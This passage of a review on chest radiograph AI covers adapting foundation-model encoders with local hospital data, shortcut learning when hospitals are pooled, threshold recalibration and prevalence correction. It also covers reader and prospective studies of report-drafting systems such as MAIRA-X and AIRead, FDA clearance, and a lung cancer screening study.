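| VinDr-CXR, mean of 7 findings | 52.0 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| RANZCR-CLiP, outline of central venous catheters (distance, lower is better) | 73.5 | 48.3 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 26.9 |

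#### How many local images were enough

For rib fractures, MedImageInsight significantly beat its public version after training on 30,000 Mayo images, while RAD-DINO needed 100,000. Both encoders needed about 100,000 images to recognize which tubes an image shows, but with tube labels MedImageInsight needed only around 50,000. Report writing took far more images. When the researchers connected the encoders to the MAIRA-2 report-writing system, neither encoder trained on fewer than a million images beat its public version on the F1 for 14 findings.

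A small hospital may not get the same result from 30,000 images. The classifier on top of each encoder was trained on about 1.5 million labelled Mayo images, however few images the encoder had received. The report-writing system used another large Mayo dataset, with 2.5 million studies for training and testing. The experiment therefore measures what further pretraining adds for an institution that already has a large labelled archive.

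Tube labels helped most on tasks that depended on a tube's position. Reports often leave out such details, so training an encoder only to match images with reports does little to teach it to represent them. The labels named only the type of tube, yet they also improved MedImageInsight's outlines. RAD-DINO still produced better outlines without any labels.

#### Results outside the Mayo Clinic

Further training on millions of images from a single institution lowered RAD-DINO's mean AUPRC on VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese dataset, from 60.2 to 57.7. Ilse and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites useful things a network learned earlier. RAD-DINO's original images came from several institutions in the United States, Spain and Brazil, so training on images from only one may have made its features narrower.

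MedImageInsight improved on the same test only after training on more than 100,000 Mayo images. Both encoders also got better at outlining most tubes in the public RANZCR-CLiP collection. Training on one institution's images can therefore help elsewhere, but a hospital can't assume that it will. The VinDr-CXR test had only about 900 images, so its results are less certain than those from Mayo.

Differences between patient groups also remained within Mayo. With all 3.5 million images, the AUPRC was about 5% lower for outpatients than for inpatients and 3% lower for non-White patients than for White patients. It was 6% lower for images from Fujifilm machines than for those from Carestream machines, although Fujifilm machines produced the largest share of the data (38%). The researchers think they selected poorer versions of some Fujifilm images because of wrong file tags, a problem that more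 images with the same tags wouldn't solve.

### More hospitals with the same number of images

Combining collections usually increases both the number of hospitals and the number of images. In *A Strong Baseline for Domain Adaptation and Generalization in Medical Imaging* (2019), a network trained on five sources scored best on all five unseen collections, but it was also trained on more images than the networks it was compared with.

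In *Mind the Gap*, Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023) kept the number of training radiographs constant. They trained ordinary image networks on either 60,000 radiographs from one collection or 15,000 from each of four, and tested them on a collection that neither training set included. The table gives the mean AUROC over six findings and "no abnormality" for one type of network. It omits the network trained solely on VinDr-CXR, which had only 15,000 images.

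| Test collection | Weakest single source | Best single source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.846 (ChestX-ray14) | 0.869 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.870 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.707 (PadChest) | 0.740 (CheXpert) | 0.739 |
| CheXpert | 0.730 (PadChest) | 0.765 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.745 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.745 (PadChest) | 0.769 (CheXpert) | 0.766 |
| PadChest | 0.804 (ChestX-ray14) | 0.824 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.828 |

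The mixture beat the weakest source everywhere, but it never beat the best one by more than 0.004. On CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the best single source did significantly better than the mixture. Each of these two datasets was the best source for the other, probably because both contain many bedside AP images and were labeled by similar software. Training on a source that resembles the new hospital can therefore work better than training on a mixture. A mixture is safer for developers who don't know where their model will run.

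The researchers combined the sources through federated learning. Each hospital keeps its images, trains a copy of the model on them and sends only the updates to a central server, which merges them. When all five collections took part with their full training sets, the smallest, VinDr-CXR, benefited most. It contributed 15,000 images, and its AUROC rose from 0.887 with local training to 0.944. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with 128,356 and 170,153 training images, gained nothing on their own patients. Large hospitals may therefore have less reason than small ones to join such a project.

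More recent experiments with a fixed number of images cover other kinds of scan. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) compares pretraining on chest CT scans from mixed sources with pretraining on a similar number from one source. The mixed set gave better results on some tasks, including one for cancer in an unseen dataset, and similar results on most of the other unseen tasks. For eye images, *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) reports that training on two pooled sources gave an AUROC 0.048 lower than training on the better source alone and 0.034 higher than training on the worse one. A pool no bigger than the smaller source gave better results than the full pool. Both results fit the pattern in radiographs, where mixing sources does more to limit the effect of a bad source than to improve on a good one.

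### Why adding a hospital can make a model worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on one collection, then added a second, and tested both versions on patients from the same two collections. Testing on these patients should have made it easy for pooling to improve accuracy. Four public collections and nine labels gave 108 combinations. For each one, they calculated accuracy separately in four groups (patients with and without the finding at each hospital) and reported the lowest.

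Adding data from the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of images constant, the share rose to 51%.

The cause is usually the shortcut that Zech and colleagues demonstrated, in which a network learns which hospital has more disease. In the data that Compton and colleagues used, 6.82% of MIMIC-CXR images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.31% of ChestX-ray14 images, so the odds of pneumonia were 5.5 times higher in MIMIC-CXR. A network that recognizes the source of an image can raise the odds it gives the same lung shadow by that factor when the image comes from MIMIC-CXR. It then misses more pneumonia in ChestX-ray14 and raises more false alarms in MIMIC-CXR.

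In 37 of the 47 combinations that got worse, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing from the hospital alone gives the right answer and fell in the other groups. A network could distinguish MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from ChestX-ray14 and PadChest with over 99% accuracy using only a square of 8 by 8 pixels from the center of the image.

Adding data from a second hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly but often reduced it for pneumonia, which is harder to see. A network may rely more on features that identify the hospital when the image offers weaker evidence of the disease. The added data also did more harm when the disease was rarer at the second hospital than at the first.

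Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. The median for pneumonia was only 0.16, so the networks typically classified about one in six images correctly in their worst group. Separate thresholds for each hospital might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The 43% applies to networks with one threshold for both hospitals, and their AUROC may have fallen less.

#### Balancing the hospitals

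Compton and colleagues then removed images without the finding from the hospital with the lower prevalence until the rates matched. Identifying the hospital then no longer helps the network predict the finding, but this method can discard a lot of data. Raising the share of pneumonia in ChestX-ray14 from 1.31% to 6.82% requires removing about four fifths of its 113,000 images.

Balancing helped in 45 of the 47 combinations where plain pooling had done harm, but only 33 of them then beat training on the first hospital alone. It made the result worse in 26 of the 61 combinations where pooling had helped. Balancing is most useful when prevalence differs greatly between hospitals and enough images remain afterward.

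Simply pooling data from several sources can also hurt pretraining. In *UniChest* (2023), a model pretrained on several sources was not consistently better than the same model pretrained on MIMIC-CXR alone, and was significantly worse for some diseases. UniChest therefore uses one part of the network to learn what the sources have in common and other parts to learn what is specific to each. Ark+'s separate output layers serve a similar purpose.

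### Adding images from the new hospital

Chamveha, Tongdee and colleagues (2020) directly tested the effect of local training data in *Local Adaptation Improves Accuracy of Deep Learning Model*. They trained one network on a collection of 705,184 radiographs from outside Thailand, and a second on the same collection plus 421,859 radiographs from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok. They held out 40% of each collection for validation and testing.

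On the Siriraj test images, the mean AUROC over 13 findings was 0.848 for the first network and 0.914 for the second. The AUROC rose for every finding, but the gains varied widely, from 0.743 to 0.854 for pneumonia and only from 0.977 to 0.985 for pleural effusion.

The second network must have learned something specific to Siriraj from the local images. It also had more training images overall, but if that had been the main cause of the gain, its AUROC on the foreign test images should have risen too. That AUROC was slightly lower than the first network's (0.894 against 0.899). Part of what the network learned may have been how Siriraj's radiologists write reports, since software extracted the labels from those reports for both training and testing.

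#### When few labelled images are available

Few hospitals can label hundreds of thousands of images. Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested cheaper ways of adapting MedImageInsight to detect pneumonia in adults and children. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the labels:

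$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP, TN, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. A detector that finds 40 of 50 cases and raises 95 false alarms on 950 other images has an MCC of 0.45.

The wording of the text prompt alone changed the MCC by up to 46% and the share of pneumonia cases found by up to 56%. A hospital that tests only one wording could therefore reject a usable model or trust one that works only with that wording.

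Combining several text and image embeddings reduced this dependence on one phrase. With few training examples, the combination beat both fine-tuning and linear probing, by up to 43% in adults and 35% in children, though typical gains may be much smaller. A classifier trained on a few images can easily overfit, while the combined embeddings rely more on what the model learned in pretraining. These results cover only pneumonia, for which the labels are unreliable.

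The results of fine-tuning can also be unpredictable at another site. In *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026), scores varied more between random seeds on images from other institutions than on images from the training source. A good result from one fine-tuned version is therefore weak evidence of how the next version will perform at the same hospital. The study also found no pretraining method or dataset that was best everywhere.

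*Leveraging Large-Scale Public Data for Artificial Intelligence-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis and Diagnosis* reports external scores for training sets of different sizes, which give a rough guide to how many labelled images training needs. Increasing the training set from about 8,000 to 40,000 images per finding raised the AUROC from 0.841 to 0.891 for pneumonia and from 0.912 to 0.944 for pneumothorax, while tuberculosis stayed at 0.99. For pneumonia, more than half of the gain came from the first doubling, to 16,000 images.

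### Recalibrating the threshold

A later version of the Thai system shows why a high AUROC at other hospitals may not be enough. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in Inspectra CXR version 5, a product of Perceptra, where three of the researchers work. The model is an extended DenseNet-121, not a foundation model. Perceptra developed it on 874,858 PA radiographs from Siriraj Hospital and tested it there and at 13 hospitals across Thailand, using thresholds chosen at Siriraj.

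| Finding | AUROC, Siriraj / 13 hospitals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of nine findings | 0.994 / 0.970 | 92.4% / 82.2% | 98.6% / 95.9% |
| Atelectasis | 0.998 / 0.983 | 91.1% / 66.9% | 99.3% / 98.9% |
| Nodule | 0.991 / 0.936 | 92.3% / 74.7% | 97.2% / 94.6% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.994 / 0.963 | 89.5% / 86.2% | 98.5% / 92.0% |
| Pleural effusion | 1.000 / 0.993 | 97.6% / 90.7% | 99.8% / 98.6% |

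The researchers attribute the lower sensitivity to the unchanged thresholds, not to poorer separation of sick and healthy patients. The thresholds can explain only part of it, because a threshold that was merely too high would have raised specificity, and specificity fell along with sensitivity for all nine findings. The drop in mean AUROC also means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs of positive and negative images rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3.0%.

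Scores may have shifted upward at some of the 13 hospitals and downward at others. If so, each hospital would need its own threshold, and pooled results would look worse than any single hospital's results after recalibration. The paper gives no results by hospital, so readers can't tell whether this happened. The tests also left out bedside AP images, which the company had excluded from development.

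The case for a new threshold is clearest for atelectasis, but even there, raising sensitivity from 67% to 90% would lower specificity from 98.9% to about 92%, if the scores follow two normal distributions of equal width. Among the 5,992 images from the 13 hospitals, the model would then find about 27 more of the 118 cases and raise roughly 380 more false alarms.

#### Setting a local threshold

To choose its own threshold, a hospital runs the model on local images with reliable labels and looks at the scores of the positive images. With 20 positive images and a target sensitivity of 90%, the threshold must lie between the 18th and 19th highest of these scores, so one or two unusual patients can move it a long way.

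Estimates from such small samples are uncertain. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR, made by the Turkish company HeviAI, at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its sensitivity for pneumothorax was 90%, but with only 21 cases the 95% confidence interval ran from 71% to 97%. For pleural effusion, with 197 cases, sensitivity was 84% and the interval was 79% to 89%.

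The 21 pneumothoraces came from 940 patients. At the same rate, a hospital would need about 8,800 patients to collect 197. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, it needs about 140 positive images, which means 2,800 radiographs if 5% are positive. It can reduce the work by searching reports for likely cases, but would then miss cases the reports don't mention.

Recalibration also requires access to the model's scores. Basar and colleagues had only the yes-or-no answers at the manufacturer's threshold, so they couldn't test another threshold or check calibration. A hospital that wants to recalibrate a commercial product should check before buying it that it provides scores.

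#### Correcting for prevalence

If only the prevalence differs, a hospital can correct the predicted probabilities without labelling any images. It multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the local odds of disease to the odds in the training data:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

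Here π is the prevalence. If 10% of the training images showed an effusion but only 2% of local patients have one, the factor is 0.0204 / 0.111, or 0.18. A predicted probability of 50% becomes about 16%. The correction assumes that effusions look the same at both hospitals and that the model's probabilities were accurate to begin with. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't improve the AUROC.

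### How much local data each remedy needs

The data required range from a single percentage to an archive of several hundred thousand images. The figures below come from different models and tasks, so they give only the order of magnitude.

| Remedy | Local data | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for prevalence | The local disease rate | Differences in how the images look |
| Combining prompts and embeddings | Few labelled images | Findings that the encoder represents poorly |
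| New threshold | About 140 positive images per finding, for a margin of five points at 90% sensitivity | Poor separation of positive and negative images |
| Fine-tuning a classifier | Probably thousands of labelled images per finding | Wrong or inconsistent labels |
| Further pretraining | 30,000 to 100,000 images for findings and a million or more for reports, plus labels for the classifier | Performance at other hospitals, which may fall |
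| Retraining with local images added | About 253,000 labelled training images in the study by Chamveha and colleagues | Wrong or inconsistent labels |

A few thousand labelled radiographs are usually enough for only the first three remedies. A hospital with that many should first check the AUROC for each finding. If the AUROC is still high but sensitivity has dropped, a new threshold may be enough. If the AUROC has dropped as well, the hospital needs a different model or further training. In either case, it has to set aside some labelled patients for a final test, because a threshold or classifier will look better on the patients used to choose it than on new ones.

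## Evidence from radiologists and clinical use

Automatic scores can't establish whether a model helps radiologists or patients. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores | How well a draft agrees with a reference report | Whether the reference is right and the differences matter |
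| Blinded ratings | How often radiologists find important errors in drafts and in human reports | What happens when a radiologist edits the draft |
| Readers working with the model | Whether drafts change speed and accuracy on a fixed set of images | Whether the effect lasts under a normal workload |
| Prospective use | Changes in time and quality during daily work | Effects on patients and, without randomization, the cause of the change |
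| Patient outcomes | Whether patients get the right treatment sooner or live longer | Whether other hospitals would see the same benefit |

This order assumes studies of equal quality. A large blinded comparison can be more informative than a small prospective study.

### Blinded ratings of MAIRA-X

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic's successor to MAIRA-2. They developed it on 2,427,411 Mayo Clinic studies of 744,860 patients, using about 81% of the studies for training. The model takes the same inputs as MAIRA-2, including the previous image and report. Besides the usual findings, it describes nine types of lines and tubes.

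For the reader study, the researchers took 600 chest X-ray studies from 2023 at Mayo's campus in Rochester, Minnesota. Half matched the usual mix of patients in intensive care, the emergency department and the wards, and 62 of these 300 showed a line or tube. The other 300 all showed at least one line or tube and included extra cases of rare and misplaced devices.

Nine radiologists, including three residents, checked the original reports and MAIRA-X's drafts without knowing which was which. Three of them rated each report while viewing the current and previous images. They corrected the text and marked an error as critical if it could affect the patient's care. Sharma and colleagues excluded 39 studies with missing or invalid ratings, which left 561 studies and 1,683 ratings of each kind of report.

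| | MAIRA-X | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without errors | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Reports with a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Reports with at least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Reports with at least one wrong sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Reports that needed no changes | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The report percentages are shares of the 1,683 ratings, so an error that only one of three radiologists marked counts as a third of a report.

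#### Equal sentences, unequal reports

The sentence scores for MAIRA-X's drafts and the original reports are almost equal mainly because they don't count omissions. A draft that leaves out a pneumothorax can still have every sentence correct. Omissions were 4.7 percentage points more common in MAIRA-X's drafts than in the original reports, while wrong sentences were 1.3 points more common.

Small differences in the error rate per sentence also add up over a whole report. The figures fit reports of about five sentences. If 2.6% of sentences are wrong and errors occur independently, 12.3% of five-sentence reports contain at least one error (1 − 0.974⁵). With 2.3% of sentences wrong, the share is 11.0%.

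Critical errors were more common in MAIRA-X drafts than in the original reports, by a statistically significant 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.9). About 77 ratings found a critical error in a MAIRA-X draft, compared with 50 for the original reports. In a hospital that reports 100,000 chest radiographs a year, the same difference would add 1,600 reports with a critical error if nobody corrected the drafts.

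The radiologists often disagreed, and more than 80% of the errors were marked by only one of the report's three reviewers. The three most senior radiologists therefore re-reviewed every case marked as having a critical error and decided by majority. This lowered the rate of critical errors to 3.1% for MAIRA-X and 1.2% for the original reports. MAIRA-X's rate was now about 2.6 times that of the original reports, up from 1.5 times, because the disputed marks had made the two kinds of report look more alike.

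Critical errors in the drafts most often concerned pneumothorax, which accounted for 18.1% of them, compared with 6.9% of critical errors in the original reports. These percentages imply 17 error marks for pneumothorax in the drafts and four in the original reports.

#### Misplaced tubes

MAIRA-X is still weak at recognizing misplaced lines and tubes, although Sharma and colleagues designed it with these devices in mind. Only 7.7% of the devices in the Mayo reports were misplaced, so a model that always wrote "in good position" would be right more than 90% of the time. Doubling the share of studies with misplaced devices in the training data raised the model's F1 for such devices, but it remained comparatively low.

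Radiologists also disagree about where a tube ends. In one example, the draft put the tip of a new central venous catheter in the upper part of the superior vena cava, the large vein above the heart. One radiologist located it in a different vein, another saw it looping into the lower neck, and the third accepted the draft. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check the position of every device on the image. Patients in intensive care often have several devices, so these checks could use up much of the time that a draft saves.

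#### A test at the training institution

All the test studies came from the Rochester campus, where Mayo plans to introduce MAIRA-X first, and all nine reviewers work there. The evaluation is therefore useful for Rochester but provides little evidence about other hospitals. The model had already been trained on data reflecting Mayo's machines, patients and reporting habits, and 91.5% of the patients in the dataset were White.

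Results on MIMIC-CXR suggest how well MAIRA-X transfers. Without training on that dataset, it had an F1 of 0.402 over 14 findings, compared with 0.427 for MAIRA-2, which had trained on it. After one pass through the MIMIC-CXR training data, MAIRA-X reached 0.472. Its word-overlap score doubled, so much of what it learned was probably the local reporting style. The reader study didn't include these drafts, and the rate of critical errors at another hospital could be higher.

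### Five models in an emergency department

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint, published in *European Radiology* in 2026) tested five models at Seoul National University Hospital. The study used frontal radiographs of 478 emergency patients with fever or respiratory symptoms, all of whom had a CT scan on the same day. Three chest radiologists rated the models' drafts and the original reports without knowing the source.

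In the table, a serious error is a disagreement that the rater considered both unacceptable and clinically significant. An acceptable report needed at most minor edits. Unsupported content means information that a single frontal image can't provide, such as a comparison with an earlier examination. The last column compares reports of lung opacity with the CT scans.

| Source | Serious error | Acceptable | Unsupported content | Lung opacity, sensitivity / specificity |
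|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 78% / 71% |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 61% / 85% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 77% / 48% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 51% / 83% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 39% / 87% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 16% / 89% |

AIRead, a commercial model from the Korean company Soombit.ai, did better than the original reports, while the four open models did worse. The CT results partly support AIRead's lead. For pleural effusion, AIRead had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 92%, compared with 43% and 97% for the radiologists. For lung opacity, AIRead was more sensitive but produced more false positives, and its Youden index was nearly the same as the radiologists' (0.48 against 0.46).

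The original reports were a low standard for comparison. Their median length was five words, and residents had written about three quarters of them. Board-certified radiologists wrote the rest during a national doctors' strike, when they had to cover emergency shifts on top of their usual work. Raters found serious errors in 15.8% of their ratings of the radiologists' reports, compared with 13.3% for the residents' reports.

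AIRead may also have had an advantage from training on radiographs from the test hospital. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in the supplement to the published version that AIRead was initially trained on about 14 million radiographs from 11 large Korean hospitals and from hospitals and clinics in the United States. If the Seoul hospital was one of the 11, the study was not an external test of AIRead. Two of the study's senior authors own shares in Soombit.ai, although an author with no ties to the company controlled the data and did the analysis.

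The open models were also at a disadvantage because they received no earlier images, lateral views or clinical information, all of which MAIRA-2 can use. MedGemma's drafts had a median length of 275 words and often listed many possible findings. This probably helps explain why it detected most lung opacities but had a specificity of only 48%.

The raters hardly agreed on which AIRead reports contained a serious error. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.07. Kappa is often low for rare events, but other raters could easily have produced a figure other than 5.3%. The blinding was probably imperfect too, since raters could easily tell a five-word report from a 275-word one.

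The gap between AI and human reports was smaller in another study, cited in the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026). Readers accepted 70.5% of AI-generated chest radiograph reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

### Radiologists working with drafts

Blinded ratings assess AI drafts as finished reports, but in practice a radiologist would correct a draft first. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a study in which five radiologists interpreted 758 chest radiographs with and without drafts from an early version of the AI model AIRead. With the drafts, reading time fell by 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds per image. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation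 in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026).

The drafts also made the five radiologists' results more alike. According to HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time*, their sensitivity for abnormalities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them. The least sensitive readers therefore improved, but the highest specificity fell from 93.4% to 87.3%, so at least one radiologist lost six points or more. Both changes would be consistent with the radiologists relying on the same drafts.

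Time savings were smaller in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, where a model suggested sentences while three radiologists wrote reports on 50 radiographs. Writing time fell by 18.3% for complex reports and by 7.8% overall, though the overall reduction could be due to chance. By contrast, in a prospective study of 18,680 radiographs cited in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, AI shortened reading time only for images on which it found nothing, from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds.

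These results are compatible, because a long report takes more typing, while a normal image mostly takes time to look at. Saving typing time is safer than saving viewing time, because radiologists who look more briefly at images that the software labels normal may miss the same findings as the software.

#### Over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

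The figures show that experience only partly protects against over-reliance. They don't measure how often over-reliance harms patients, because real software may be wrong less often than in this experiment. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians also followed incorrect advice on chest radiographs, even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable.

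None of these experiments tested whole draft reports, where omissions may be more dangerous than incorrect statements. A radiologist can check each sentence of a draft against the image, but has no sentence to check when the draft omits a finding. Researchers could test this by deleting a visible finding from some drafts and counting how often radiologists sign the report without it. Sharma and colleagues did not measure over-reliance or reading time for MAIRA-X.

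### Prospective studies

#### Northwestern Medicine

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied draft reports written by AI in daily use at Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals based in Chicago. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists there used the drafts for 11,980 radiographs, 82% of which were of the chest. The researchers compared these with 11,980 radiographs that the same radiologists had reported before they had access to the drafts.

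Mean documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29.4 seconds with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds. Huang and colleagues put the total saving at over 63 hours, or about 19 seconds per radiograph. The two figures may differ because the 29.4-second figure gives more weight to radiologists who reported few images.

The study was not randomized. Radiologists selected the draft as a template in their reporting software and may have preferred it for simpler cases. A control group of radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no clear change in speed over the same period, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation.

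Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports, half of them written with drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Corrections after signing were about equally rare, with 17 among the reports written with drafts and 16 among the earlier ones. These checks can rule out a large drop in quality but not a small one. A study with 80% power would need about 2,200 reports per group to detect a rise in critical errors from 3.0%, the rate in the original reports, to 4.6%, the rate in MAIRA-X's drafts. The corrections also leave out errors that nobody noticed.

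Huang and colleagues also tested whether software could use the drafts to flag urgent, unexpected pneumothoraces. The software screened 97,651 radiographs in real time but sent no alerts to doctors. It flagged 78, and 56 of these showed a pneumothorax. Of the 33 cases that met all the criteria and had led a radiologist to call the clinical team, the software had flagged 24, a sensitivity of 73% (95% confidence interval roughly 56% to 85%).

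The flags were ready after a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, the emergency department sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax and called them back six hours later. An alert might have prevented this, but the test sent no alerts, so it can't show how doctors would have responded.

#### A randomized study in China

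In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without drafts from Janus-Pro-CXR. The model has 1 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. A radiologist from each group reported on each of 296 patients at three hospitals, and a senior radiologist then reviewed and finalized the reports.

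AI-generated drafts shortened the mean time per report from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds (18.3%). Five experienced radiologists gave the assisted reports a mean quality score of 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.12 for the unassisted reports. Each group had only ten radiologists, so differences in skill or speed could account for part of the gap. The main trial also excluded patients who had earlier images or a lateral view, so it tested simpler cases than many hospitals see.

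The assisted radiologists diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients and the others in 36.1%, a difference of about 48 patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts made junior radiologists confident enough to turn tentative observations into definite diagnoses. But over-reliance on a model that reports pneumonia too often would also increase the number of diagnoses. The reference standard was the signed report, which a senior radiologist had based on the junior radiologists' versions, so it can't show independently how many of the additional diagnoses were right.

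### FDA clearance of a foundation-model product

DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, marks suspected abnormalities on the image but doesn't draft reports. According to Imaging Technology News, it covers four categories: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and the lung roots, and abnormalities of the pleural space, such as pneumothorax. Hall reports that the clearance is for adjunctive use, so a radiologist still has to interpret the image.

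The FDA cleared the product through its 510(k) process, which requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not make the new device less safe or effective. The FDA can ask for performance tests, but the manufacturer usually doesn't have to show that patients fare better with the device.

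A clearance allows DeepHealth to sell the product for the stated use, but it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy at every hospital. It also doesn't cover other tasks that the company may build on the same foundation model, such as checking the position of tubes. European customers already use a version based on this model for more than 2.8 million examinations a year, but that figure doesn't show how accurate it is. To judge accuracy, a hospital needs to know the sensitivity and specificity for each category, how many positive cases the test included and which hospitals they came from.

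Articles linked by Hall report that the FDA has granted breakthrough device designations to two report-drafting products, Aidoc's First Read and a generative vision-language model for chest X-rays. This designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority review, but doesn't by itself allow it to sell the product.

### 209 cancers and the missing comparison

*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, December 2026) reports on a study of 494,688 routine chest radiographs from 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Software from the Czech company Carebot analyzed the images, radiologists reviewed them, and an external panel checked those the software had flagged. The reviewers selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up, which led to the diagnosis of 209 previously unknown cancers.

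The result is weak evidence for foundation models because Cipriano describes the product as CE-marked AI software and doesn't identify it as a foundation model. The result also can't show how many cancers would have been missed without the software. The software analyzed every eligible radiograph, so there was no comparison group read by radiologists alone. Radiologists might have found many of the 209 cancers anyway, and the external panel may have found others. Carebot's chief technology officer presented the study.

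About one in 21 examinations selected for follow-up led to a new cancer diagnosis. Some of the patients without a new cancer diagnosis probably had unnecessary CT scans or biopsies, although others may have had a different disease that required treatment. Researchers can't calculate the software's sensitivity from this study unless they also find out which unflagged patients later developed cancer.

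Among patients with a first diagnosis of lung cancer, 44.1% had stage I to III disease, compared with 29.3% of patients whose cancer was already known or treated. Known cancers have had more time to spread or return, so this difference doesn't show that the software led to earlier diagnosis. A fair comparison would randomly assign hospitals or time periods to reading with or without the software. It would also have to count deaths, since patients can appear to survive longer only because doctors found the cancer earlier.
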